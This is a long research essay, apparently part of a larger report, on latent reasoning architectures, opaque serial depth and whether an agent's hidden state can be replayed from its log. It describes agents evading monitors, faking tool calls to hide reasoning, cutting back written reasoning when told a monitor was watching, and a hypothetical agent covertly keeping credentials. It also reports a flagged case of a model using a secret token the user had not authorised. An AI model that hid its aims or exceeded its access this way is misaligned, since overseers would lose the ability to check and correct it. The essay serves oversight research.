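Text written between thoughts gives some of the same protection. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes VITAL, a method in which a model reasons partly in vectors and partly in words. The written parts contain a larger share of numbers than an ordinary chain of thought, possibly because the model is writing down intermediate results. When the researchers added random noise to the hidden states of a small Llama model during arithmetic problems, VITAL was clearly more robust than Coconut. The protection is partial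 because later tokens can still attend to the keys and values of earlier thoughts and pick up their errors. An investigator who replayed two days of such a run could trust the result more than a replay of one unbroken chain of continuous thoughts, but couldn't assume that each stretch of text had cleared the earlier errors.

Another option is to turn the thoughts into tokens. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) converts continuous states into special latent tokens and lists a smaller build-up of errors among the benefits. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) go further with a method called Abstract Chain-of-Thought. They add 64 initially meaningless symbols to a model's vocabulary and let the model write up to 128 of them before it answers.

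To teach the model to use the symbols, they line up a question, a written solution, a row of symbols and the answer. They block the answer from attending to the written solution, so the solution can influence the answer only through the vectors at the symbols' positions. In the first round, the symbols are chosen at random, so the choice of symbols carries no information about the problem, but the vectors computed at their positions do. They next train the model to produce symbols from the question alone. After three rounds, reinforcement learning rewards the sequences that lead to good answers.

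The finished model, based on Qwen3-8B, solved 90.8% of a set of mathematics problems using an average of 144 tokens. A version trained to reason in words solved 92.6% using an average of 1,671 tokens. Shuffling the symbols before the model answered lowered its accuracy by about eight percentage points, so its answers depend on their order.

This reasoning is as easy to rebuild as any text. The log needs six bits per symbol, or at most 96 bytes per sequence, and one ordinary pass over it regenerates every vector. There is no noise to reproduce and no hidden step count. Yet someone reading the migration agent's log would see its complete reasoning only as a row of arbitrary labels. Ramji and colleagues recommend the method where people don't need to read the intermediate reasoning, and suggest that the symbols could also give researchers something new to monitor. So far they have found patterns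 in how often the model uses each symbol, but haven't worked out what each one means.

### Text with a vector alongside

Coconut puts vectors where words would have been. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the words and add a vector next to them. Their model writes ordinary text and samples a token at every step. But it doesn't discard the vector from its top layer afterwards, as an ordinary transformer does. It combines that vector with the embedding of the new token, and the result becomes the next input:

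uₜ = (Wᴴ hₜ₋₁) ⊙ σ(Wᴳ eₜ)

Here hₜ₋₁ is the previous top-layer vector, eₜ is the embedding of the token just written, and Wᴴ and Wᴳ are grids of learned weights. The function σ turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. Most of the next input's content comes from the vector, and the token controls how much of each entry gets through. For example, if an entry in the vector is 2 and the token's multiplier for it is 0.25, the next input gets 0.5.

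Wang and colleagues chose this arrangement because they feared a model could learn to ignore the vector if they simply added it to the embedding. A smaller experiment showed no sign of this.

Training such a model step by step would be very slow, since every input depends on the previous output. The researchers avoid this by processing the whole text several times. The first pass is the same as in an ordinary transformer. For the second, they move each top-layer vector one position to the right, combine it with the token there, and run all the positions again at once. A third pass does the same with the vectors from the second. Most of the training uses only the first pass, and the extra passes come near the end.

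They trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. After further training to follow instructions, the best one solved 70.7% of a set of school math problems, or 73.1% when it also went over the question a second time with the vectors included. The same model with the vector switched off solved 68.1%. An ordinary transformer trained on 400 billion tokens solved 68.4%, and one trained on a trillion solved 70.1%. The extra passes meant that training took about 1.5 times as much compute per token, so the comparison with the 400-billion-token transformer slightly favors the new design. The comparison with the vector switched off is fairer, and it shows a small but real gain of 2.6 percentage points. Using the vector slowed the model down by only about 2%, so a company could adopt the design at little cost.

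The model has to carry its vector through thousands of steps, many more than in training. A version trained with at most two passes became unstable when Wang and colleagues ran it for longer. Using three passes in 3% of the training batches fixed this, and the vectors then stayed stable over 1,000 passes. The same recipe failed when they doubled the training to 400 billion tokens, and they had to use more of the longer passes to restore stability. They say they don't know exactly why three passes are usually enough.

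This stability also makes the state easier to rebuild. Repeating the combined steps in order reproduces it, apart from rounding, but this takes one step for every token the agent wrote, which would be slow for a two-day run. A single ordinary pass over the transcript gives the wrong state, because the model computed each written token's keys and values from the combined input, not from the token's embedding alone.

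The training method suggests a shortcut. Imagine that each vector is a single number, equal to 1 plus half the previous vector, and that the first pass leaves out the previous vector. The passes then approach the true values like this:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in order | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| First pass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second pass | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
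| Third pass | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

Each pass makes one more position exactly right and at least halves the errors at later positions. If each vector were instead 1 plus 1.1 times the previous one, errors at distant positions would shrink slowly at first, and the investigator would need about as many passes as a long text has tokens.

Wang and colleagues tested the shortcut on four solutions to mathematics problems, averaging 420 tokens. After three passes, the rebuilt keys and values differed from the originals by about 1.2%, and the most probable next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. Further passes helped little. Most of the remaining difference seems to be rounding, since a single pass using the actual vectors from the original run still left an error of about 1%. Four short solutions from a small model are weak evidence about an agent that works for days, but they do show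 that leaving the vector out of the transcript doesn't necessarily mean it is lost.

An investigator would also have to know that the vector existed. The same model can run with or without it, using the same weights, and produces ordinary text either way. The operator can choose whether to process the prompt once or twice. The transcript doesn't record either setting, so an investigator who assumed the model was an ordinary transformer would rebuild a state that the agent never had.

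### What can be rebuilt

The table applies if the investigator still has the exact model and its software settings. The vectors in the last row are carried over from earlier sessions and may depend on several logs.

| State | From the tokens alone | What else a replay may need | When it is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache | Yes | The rules for evicting or compressing entries | Part of the text is missing |
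| Recurrent state | Yes | The state at the start, if it wasn't empty | The log begins partway through the run |
| State from abstract symbols | Yes, in one ordinary pass | Nothing beyond the usual cache settings | The operator deletes the symbols |
| Coconut thoughts | Yes, if their number is fixed | The number of thoughts in each stretch | Rounding errors grow along a long chain |
| Soft tokens without noise | Yes, if their number is fixed | The number of steps and the mixing settings | Rounding errors grow along a long chain |
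| Soft tokens with noise | No | The seed and the order of the random draws | Nobody kept the seed or the vectors |
| Full-bandwidth state | Yes, by repeating the combined steps | Whether the vector was on, and how the model processed the prompt | Rounding errors grow in an unstable model |
| Memory vector | Not from the current log | The records of every run that contributed to it | One of those records is missing |

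## How much can a model work out before it must write something readable?

An ordinary transformer can store gigabytes of hidden state, but its architecture prevents it from carrying out a long chain of reasoning without writing something down. Other architectures raise the limit on the chain's length, some slightly and some enormously.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

In a transformer, a layer can read only what lower layers computed at earlier tokens, so hidden information moves up at least one layer each time the model builds on it. Once the information reaches the top layer, it can affect later steps only through the choice of the next token.

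A hypothetical migration agent has only three layers, each of which can look up one fact. To work out who would notice an extra copy of the credentials, it has to find which server holds the access records, which program scans that server, which team gets the program's alerts, and who is on duty in that team. Layer 1 finds the server, layer 2 uses that to find the program, and layer 3 uses that to find the team, which leaves no layer for the fourth lookup. Moving on to the next token doesn't help, because layer 1 there has no access to layer 3's earlier result. But if the model writes the team's name, the name enters the bottom layer as an embedding, and layer 1 can look up who is on duty.

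Writing a hundred filler words instead wouldn't get the model to the fourth answer. The extra positions would let it look up more things at the same time, but every chain of lookups would still end at layer 3.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that a transformer has to use its chain of thought for any sufficiently long serial reasoning, in which each step needs the result of the one before. They also say people can usually understand this text, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. Only the first claim follows from the architecture. A model could in principle give its words private meanings, or write out harmless reasoning while the incriminating part stays in its activations. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, but think harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection probably do.

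### Counting the steps

The number of layers roughly indicates how long a hidden chain can be, but engineers can divide the same computation into layers in different ways. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use circuit depth, a measure from the theory of computation. A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations called gates, each taking at most two numbers. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output.

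Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but a computer with enough processors can do it in three steps by adding four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. The number of steps a calculation would take with unlimited processors is called its depth. A sum of n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up. Depth therefore distinguishes reasoning that has to happen in order from reasoning that can happen all at once.

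Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative result with zero. Units in the first layer have only one input, so they just multiply and apply the zero rule, for a depth of 2. The second layer multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the zero rule, for a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The output multiplies and adds, for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9. Making a network wider adds much less depth than adding layers. Doubling both hidden layers to eight units would raise the total only to 11, while adding a third hidden layer of four units would raise it to 13.

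Many different circuits compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. The size limit rules out an enormous table listing the answer to every possible input, which would be shallow but impossible to build. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually too hard, but any circuit that works gives an upper limit on the minimum depth. The published figures are all upper limits of this kind, not measurements of how much hidden reasoning a model actually does.

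Opaque serial depth is a version of circuit depth that measures the longest path that doesn't pass through a point where information is readable. The readable points are normally the prompt and the tokens the model emits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network that is shallow by this measure would have difficulty doing much planning in a single pass. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve some problems that ordinary step-by-step programs solve efficiently, including planning in Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choosing a series of actions with uncertain outcomes. But the theory describes what happens as problems grow without limit, so the company can't use it to determine how elaborate a plan its own agent could form before writing anything.

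### Up, right and down

A model's computation can be drawn as a grid, with the tokens from left to right and the layers from bottom to top. In an ordinary transformer, attention carries information to the right, but only while it moves up a layer. A hidden path therefore has at most L steps in a model with L layers. Each step involves sums over the D numbers in a vector and over the T tokens in the text, so the depth is

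O(L(log T + log D))

The O means that the depth grows no faster than the expression in brackets, apart from a constant factor.

A recurrent layer passes its state to the next token without moving up. A path can now take L steps up and T steps to the right, which gives

O((L + T) log D)

Continuous thoughts also let information move down, from the top layer back to the bottom. Each thought adds another full climb through the layers, so with T_cot thoughts the depth is

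O(L × T_cot × (log T + log D))

Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume here that nobody can read the thoughts. If people could reliably translate them into words, each thought would end the hidden path, as a written token does.

If a model keeps a memory of vectors from one query to the next, no formula in L, T and D can cap the depth of its hidden work, because each query can continue the hidden work of earlier ones. The depth then depends on how many times the model has used its memory.

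The last column of this table gives a rough count of layer-sized steps, ignoring logarithms. It assumes 60 layers and either 100,000 tokens or 1,000 continuous thoughts.

| Design | How hidden information can move | Bound on depth | Layer-sized steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Up, and to the right only while going up | O(L(log T + log D)) | 60 |
| Recurrent network | Up, or to the right within a layer | O((L + T) log D) | 100,060 |
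| Continuous thoughts | Up, to the right, and from the top back to the bottom | O(L × T_cot × (log T + log D)) | 60,000 |
| Unreadable lasting memory | From one query into later ones as well | None in terms of L, T and D | Grows with every use |

A recurrent network can write a clear word at every token and still have the depth in the second row, because its hidden state passes from one token to the next alongside the words.

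Two designs with similar depth may also differ in how much they can do at each step. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) relates reasoning in vectors to circuits whose depth grows with the size of the problem, and argues that the strength of this kind of reasoning is working on many parts of a problem in parallel. The advantage of written reasoning is that random sampling lets a model count things approximately. A thousand continuous thoughts could therefore do more than a thousand written tokens on some problems and less on others.

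Brown-Cohen and colleagues also calculated the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models by hand, at the longest text each model accepts.

| Model | Parameters | Upper limit on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only about 2.6 times the depth. The length of the text, T, affects depth even less. For the largest model, the depth is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, so doubling the length adds 20.

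Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator takes a few seconds where the hand calculation can take hours, but its results are about 28% higher because it misses some shortcuts. It gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, about 11 billion of them active for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that splitting a model into experts probably reduces its depth, but the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers, which may account for much of the difference.

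### What counts as readable

All these numbers depend on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the choice to the user and suggest two tests. One is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at that point. The other is whether training made the information there resemble human language.

Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, developed the second test into a set of rules. The model must have learned to produce the output at that point from material humans can understand, such as prose, computer code or images. Developers must not have added outputs without a human meaning, such as continuous vectors or invented symbols, or modified the model to treat its words as a code for some other kind of data. Training must not treat the words as continuous quantities and adjust them slightly to suit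 the layers that process them next, as the training of continuous thoughts does.

The rule about codes closes a loophole involving natural language autoencoders, which are trained to describe a model's hidden vectors in words and then rebuild the vectors from the description. A developer could insert one between every two steps of a continuous-thought model and claim that the model now reasons in text. If the descriptions were long enough to rebuild each vector almost perfectly, the model would work as before, and the text might mean nothing to a reader. Sheffield and colleagues would still count the whole chain as hidden.

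A developer can apply these rules before training a model, because they depend only on the design, the training method and how the developer intends to run the model. They don't account for later changes to the text, so if reinforcement learning gradually turns the chain of thought into gibberish, its tokens still count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues chose this approach because nobody can predict how legible a model's reasoning will stay. A low depth therefore guarantees only that long reasoning passes through tokens that started out as human language, and an overseer may still not understand them.

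Under these rules, an ordinary model that reasons in text has the same opaque serial depth over a whole run as in a single pass. This holds even if it replaces old text with written summaries, keeps written notes or exchanges written messages with other agents. If the migration agent is an ordinary transformer, its two days of work have the same depth as writing one token.

Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula for the depth of a standard transformer:

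L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the number of entries in a vector, and S is the length of the text in tokens. The marks ⌈ and ⌉ mean rounding up. The terms with d come from the large sums in each layer's attention and feed-forward parts, and the term with S comes from adding up values over the text.

In a model with 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per vector and room for 131,072 tokens, each layer has a depth of 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, because log₂ 8,192 is 13 and log₂ 131,072 is 17. The whole pass has a depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling the text would add 60, and doubling the width would add 240. If the same model had 1,000 continuous thoughts before its next word, the depth would be about 5.2 million.

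### Numbers that depend on the gates

The 5,160 can't be compared with the 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B because the two groups use different gates. Both groups worked out a figure for Gemma 3 1B by hand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,490, and Sheffield and colleagues got 1,954.

Sheffield and colleagues let a gate perform any operation on two 32-bit inputs. Gemma's activations have 16 bits each, so two fit into one input. A single gate can also multiply two activations by their weights, add the products and apply a further function to the result, which would take several gates under the other definition. With these savings, each of the 22 layers that attend to a limited window of text has a depth of 73, and each of the four that attend to the whole text has a depth of 79. Choosing the output token adds another 32. The total depth is 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

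A developer could therefore make a model look shallower just by counting depth differently. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that a company with a secret architecture report its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculating both the same way.

By Sheffield and colleagues' count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model, is one of the deepest because of a procedure that has little to do with reasoning. Twice in each of its 61 layers, it repeatedly rescales 16 numbers until they are in balance. Each run of this procedure has a depth of 100, so together they add 2 × 61 × 100 = 12,200. The procedure couldn't contain a plan, because it handles so few numbers and has no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues call the high score a flaw in their definition and suggest giving more weight to paths that involve more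 computation.

The flaw matters less for very large differences. Across open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so a model with 16 times as many would be about twice as deep. Sheffield and colleagues estimate from this that ordinary transformers would get about 22% deeper each year if training compute keeps increasing at its historical rate. At that pace, matching the thousandfold increase from 1,000 continuous thoughts would take about 34 years.

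### Recurrence with a shortcut

Sheffield and colleagues conclude that Mamba is only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer, even when the operator runs it one token at a time. Mamba is recurrent, but the definition of depth uses the shallowest circuit, and the parallel scan provides a shallow one. The scan merges two consecutive updates into a single update of the same kind, so a chip can join 131,072 updates in pairs, then join the results in pairs, and so on, finishing after 17 rounds.

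The DeltaNet layers in Kimi-K3 allow a similar but less effective shortcut. Their updates mix the entries of the state, so combining two updates means multiplying matrices, and each multiplication contains further sums. The added depth still grows only as a power of the logarithm of the text's length. Sheffield and colleagues find Kimi-K3's extra depth somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from more layers.

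No such shortcut is known for recurrent networks in general. Suppose that the state is a single number that changes at each token according to

hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

After two tokens, the state is tanh(2 tanh(2h₀ + x₁) + x₂), and no single update of the same form gives that result. For a realistic state with thousands of numbers, the only practical way to compute it is one token at a time, so the depth grows with every token, as in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formula.

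A recurrent state therefore allows long hidden reasoning only with some kinds of update. The restriction on Mamba's updates that lets it train quickly on parallel chips also limits how many steps it can compute in sequence, and developers have a commercial reason to keep that restriction.

### Loops and shared caches

A looped transformer adds depth by repeating some of its layers before it outputs a token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, an open model with two layers at the bottom, four in a loop and two at the top. With 32 loops, its eight layers give an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

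The extra loops help most with problems that need reasoning. Geiping and colleagues trained a looped and an unlooped version of Huginn on the same 180 billion tokens. With 32 loops, the looped version solved 9.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the unlooped version solved 1.8%. The difference was smaller on science questions that mainly required recalling facts. These results show that extra depth can help a model, but the looped version used far more computation, so they don't show that looping is the best use of a given amount of computation.

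If each loop keeps its own keys and values, and reads only those that the same loop or earlier ones wrote at previous tokens, hidden information still moves only upwards. In that case, Sheffield and colleagues multiply the depth of one pass by the number of loops. The 60-layer model run twice per token would have a depth of 10,320, the same as a 120-layer model. But keeping separate keys and values for every loop takes a lot of memory, and one way of reducing that memory use changes the depth completely.

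Geiping and colleagues gave Huginn a fixed number of cache slots per token, for example 16. With 16 slots, loop 17 overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 18 overwrites what loop 2 stored, and so on. At the next token, loop 1 reads its usual slot for the earlier token, which now contains what loop 17 stored. The model can build on that result, which took 16 loops to produce, for another 16 loops and store the new result for the following token. Each token adds about 16 loops of four layers, or 64 layers, to the longest hidden path. After 1,000 tokens, the path could be about 64,000 layers long, although the model never runs more than 32 loops for any one token.

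Two of their other techniques can have the same effect. One lets the model stop looping early on easy tokens. Later tokens then attend to the deepest entry available, so their first loops may read an earlier token's finished result. The other starts each token's loops from the previous token's final hidden state.

Sheffield and colleagues conclude that sharing the cache across loops makes the depth grow in proportion to the number of tokens. An operator may still have good reason to share it, because doing so saves memory. On a test of conversational ability, Huginn scored 5.86 with only four cache slots and 5.63 with its normal cache, so saving memory did not measurably lower its score. A developer who disclosed only the number of loops per token would leave out whether those loops share a cache, which matters most here.

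Still, a long path through a shared cache doesn't mean that the model reasons along it. Geiping and colleagues introduced sharing after training, so Huginn was not trained to use the path, though a model trained with a shared cache might learn to.

### Deep states that can still be rebuilt

This extra depth doesn't prevent a replay. In the tanh example, the starting state and the logged tokens fix every later state. With a shared cache, running the same tokens through the same loops in the same order gives the investigator the same cache entries. Huginn's loops start from random numbers at each token, so an exact replay would need the seed. But Geiping and colleagues found that the model moves along similar paths from different starting points, so a replay without the seed might come close.

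Depth makes a replay slower, because an investigator has to recompute a deep recurrent state one token at a time, however many chips are available.

A model can do a lot of computation before writing anything readable, even when the log contains everything needed to replay that computation. The clearest example is the model that Ramji and colleagues trained to use abstract symbols. Because the symbols have no human meaning, Sheffield and colleagues count a full pass of hidden depth for each one. With 128 symbols, the hidden depth is 128 times that of a single pass.

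Conversely, a short hidden path can be impossible to recover. If a model produces one soft token with random noise and then writes an ordinary word, the path is only two passes long, but nobody can recover the vector between them if the random seed wasn't saved.

| Design | Opaque serial depth | Can a replay rebuild the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | One pass, however long the run | Yes |
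| Mamba or DeltaNet layers | Moderately more than a comparable transformer | Yes |
| Looped transformer with a separate cache for each loop | One pass for every loop | Yes, with the seed if the loops start from noise |
| Looped transformer with a shared cache | Grows with every token | Yes, with the seed if the loops start from noise |
| Nonlinear recurrent network | Grows with every token | Yes, token by token |
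| Abstract symbols | One pass for every symbol | Yes, in one ordinary pass |
| Coconut | One pass for every thought | Yes, if the number of thoughts is known |
| Soft tokens with noise | One pass for every soft token | Only with the seed or the saved vectors |
| Unreadable lasting memory | Grows with each round of reading and writing | Only with the records of earlier runs |

Some states that a replay can rebuild from the log are therefore at least as deep as a chain of continuous thoughts. If the migration agent were a nonlinear recurrent network, it could spend two days refining a plan to keep its access without writing any of it down. The company could later rebuild every state in which the agent had worked on the plan, but while the agent was running, it would not have had to reveal the plan in the text the overseer was reading.

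### How low is low enough?

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute doubts that limiting depth helps much unless the limit is very strict. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 post, he asked experts on circuit complexity about looped transformers. They agreed that to get much out of a bound on depth, "you have to bound it very low". A depth in the hundreds, which the post takes to mean layers, would be a "fake bound".

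Proposed thresholds vary widely. The same post cites the safety researcher Fabien Roger, who considered a model to be relying mainly on text if no hidden path exceeded 100,000 serial operations. He counted about 400 serial operations in a pass through GPT-3, so a model of that depth could make 250 passes between words without exceeding his threshold. Under Sheffield and colleagues' formula, the 60-layer model would reach 100,000 operations after about 19 passes.

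Measuring what models can do without writing anything might be more useful. The post cites an estimate that models need only about 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of task they can complete without a chain of thought. If that held, doubling the layers would make the feasible tasks about six times as long. The post cautions that the experiments had several confounding factors and that repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. It also reports Joey Yudelson's rough calculation that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in SHADE-Arena, a sabotage test. A modest increase in depth could therefore improve a model's hidden problem-solving much more than its ability to deceive an overseer.

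Irving's objection also applies to ordinary transformers, since their depth is already in the thousands by either group's count. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, argues that a looped model that does more work in its activations may write fewer reasoning tokens, but that making a model larger would have the same effect. The post agrees that a looped model deserves no more concern than an ordinary one of equal depth.

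Looped models can be easier to deepen than ordinary transformers. A developer who wants a deeper ordinary transformer has to train a new one, but can sometimes run a looped model for more loops without retraining. Huginn trained with 32 loops on average and could make use of 64. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, compares the number of loops to a dial that a company could set low at first and turn up later. It's unclear how far a company could increase the number in practice. According to an AI-written literature survey in the post, no larger model has exceeded Huginn's average of 32 loops. A later model called Ouro uses four, and Loopie, the largest looped model so far, uses two.

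How much hidden reasoning an agent needs also depends on how its overseers check it. During the attack on Hugging Face, the agents faked some of their tool calls. Greenblatt argues that with more hidden reasoning, agents could build an elaborate false record this way. According to the post, an agent that found a way to fake its tool results could hide its later reasoning inside the faked calls, so it wouldn't need to work out a whole escape plan before writing anything. The post's guess is that twice the depth of GPT-4 isn't enough to find a reliable method, but that 10 or 20 times might be. By that estimate, the migration agent could become dangerous at a depth far below that of 1,000 continuous thoughts.

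## Can an aim go unread in a state that the log fully determines?

An agent that writes ordinary text can act on an aim that no reader would find in its words, even though its log is enough to rebuild every vector it computed. Researchers have shown this for simple goals that they gave a model. There is much less evidence about goals that a model forms on its own or carries through days of work.

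### Answers without working

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on problems they had to answer without any written reasoning. In one task the models multiplied two four-digit numbers, and in another they worked out five to seven nested arithmetic operations. Each model first saw ten solved examples. In some runs, the researchers also inserted filler between the question and the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler was the same for every question, so it contained no information about the problem.

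The filler only added positions where the models could compute in parallel. Some models gave clearly better answers with it, and others didn't. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, with filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
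| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, going from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic. Baherwani and colleagues treat that figure and those for GPT-5.5 with caution, because the services that run these models don't let users insert text into the model's own turn. This restriction may have skewed the comparison.

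The scores without filler matter at least as much as the gains. GPT-5.5 solved nearly every arithmetic problem without writing any steps, so its log would contain only the questions and its answers.

The working did leave traces in the vectors. The researchers trained a simple classifier on Qwen3-235B's vectors at the filler positions, on a task that required counting the variables in a piece of code. From layer 15 upwards, the classifier predicted the correct answer better with the most helpful filler than with no filler. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a monitor with access to the vectors could notice computation that a reader of the text would miss. But they don't know what the model was computing there. In one multiplication test, the filler still helped when they blocked its positions from attending to the question, so part of the benefit must have had another cause.

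### Who supplied the goal?

In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 had a goal besides multiplying, set in the system prompt. It had to answer "N/A" instead of giving the product whenever the product met a certain condition. The easiest condition was that the product was odd. Opus 4.5 followed the instruction for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and for 44.5% with it, and when it did give a product, it was as accurate as before. Filler did not significantly help with two harder conditions, which involved remainders after division by 3 and by 7.

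The easy version takes very little reasoning. A product is odd only if both numbers are odd, so a model only has to check two final digits. Opus 4.5 still missed more than half the cases. Qwen3-235B followed the same instruction for 98.8% of odd products with filler, but its multiplication became much worse. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that it had learned a shortcut at the expense of its main task.

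In this experiment, anyone with the log could read the goal in the system prompt. Only the check on the numbers was unwritten. Even without the system prompt, someone who collected enough answers could have noticed that "N/A" kept appearing for odd products. Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, went further and trained a hidden objective into a model. The model pursued it through several unwritten steps, and a monitor reading its output detected almost nothing.

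When researchers write a goal into a prompt or train it into a model, they learn what the model can do without its goal being detected, but not whether it would develop such a goal by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model on September 3, describes a test that falls in between, because the goal came from the prompt but the concealment came from the model. OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server, and in some runs added that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote much less reasoning in those runs, though nobody had asked it to hide anything, and the monitor caught fewer of the attacks. Without that notice, the monitor caught them all. A different monitor, which could also see Astra's actions, caught every attack in either case.

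To check for behavior that nobody requested, OpenAI had Astra write a new final turn for each of 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged 34 of these turns as seriously misaligned, about half as many as for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It judged none of them to be part of a broader misaligned plan. This is good news, but the method could easily miss a carried aim. The monitor could judge only what it could see, and Astra wrote only the last turn of each task, so an aim that takes two days to develop would not have had time to form.

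One of the flagged cases resembles the server migration. A user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra looked through the service's settings, found its secret access token and used the token to read messages as if it were the service. The user had asked for debugging, but had not clearly authorised this. It is easy to find the act in the log, but much harder to establish from one turn whether Astra took the token only to finish the job or had some further use for it.

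### How much thinking fits between two words?

Researchers often express a model's ability as a time horizon. If its 50% horizon is ten minutes, it solves about half of the problems that take a person ten minutes. Redwood Research's *measuring no cot math time horizon* measures this for competition math problems solved in a single pass, without a chain of thought. The best result was about 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling roughly every nine months. With written reasoning, the best models could probably handle problems that take people several hours. Redwood Research calls 3.5 minutes "pretty scary" but is somewhat reassured that the horizon with written reasoning is so much longer and is growing faster.

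The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tested Astra before its release, found a much longer horizon. Its results, included in OpenAI's system card, show Astra reaching 30.9 minutes on mathematics competition problems, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about 8.6 times as long, or just over three doublings, which would take about 28 months at one doubling every nine months. The two models were released eight weeks apart, according to the dates in *인간이 읽을 수 없는 지능이 나타났다"…선 넘기 시작한 GPT-6?*, a report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS.

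UK AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate its score. An informal test that circulated in September avoided this by generating its problems at random. The models received long lists of simple calculations on a few variables and had to give only the final value. Astra could follow lists about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could before its success rate fell to half. The tester then noticed that Astra could sometimes predict the result of a long list without working through every step, and switched to operations that leave less room for such shortcuts. Every model scored lower on the new versions, but Astra still led by a factor of about three. The tester calls the lead surprising but says it doesn't prove anything by itself.

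Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* cites another independent test, in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without written reasoning were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 completed half of the tasks, Astra would complete about 90%. Together, these results make it unlikely that contamination explains the whole jump, though the size of the jump remains uncertain.

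Half an hour of hidden thought about competition mathematics differs from half an hour of hidden plotting, because a competition problem states everything at the start and has one correct answer. A plan to keep administrator access depends on facts that arrive over two days, such as who checks the server logs and when the access expires. An agent built on an ordinary transformer also couldn't join many half-hour stretches of hidden thought into one long plan without writing something down in between.

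However, many aims don't need a long plan. A person needs only a few seconds to apply an inclination such as keeping a copy of any credentials that are about to expire. An agent could work out afresh at every step whether to act on it, without storing anything or writing anything down. Even earlier models had long enough horizons for that.

### Replaying and rewording the log

Once the company with the migration agent has found the copied credentials, it can test for such an aim by replaying the log unchanged, or by rewording the agent's text and running the model on the new version.

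Replaying the log up to the moment before the agent copied the credentials restores its hidden state, including any aim encoded there. The engineers then let the agent continue 100 times, using simulated servers because the real ones have since changed. If it copies the credentials in 40 of those continuations, the original act was not a fluke. The engineers can also examine the restored state and experiment on it, but so far they have learned only how often the agent copies the credentials, not why.

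Rewording removes part of what the replay preserves. A person or another model rewords the agent's prose without changing its meaning, leaving commands, file names and numbers alone because the work depends on them. The agent's model then computes new keys and values from the reworded text. These should still contain anything that came from the text's meaning, but anything that depended on the exact words may be gone.

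Comparing two runs is informative because the log records the outcome of every random choice of token. Suppose the agent keeps its access in one run but not in the other, with the same weights, prompt and tool results. Unless rounding caused the runs to diverge, the agent must have written different tokens somewhere. Those tokens differ either in meaning, which a careful reader could find, or only in wording.

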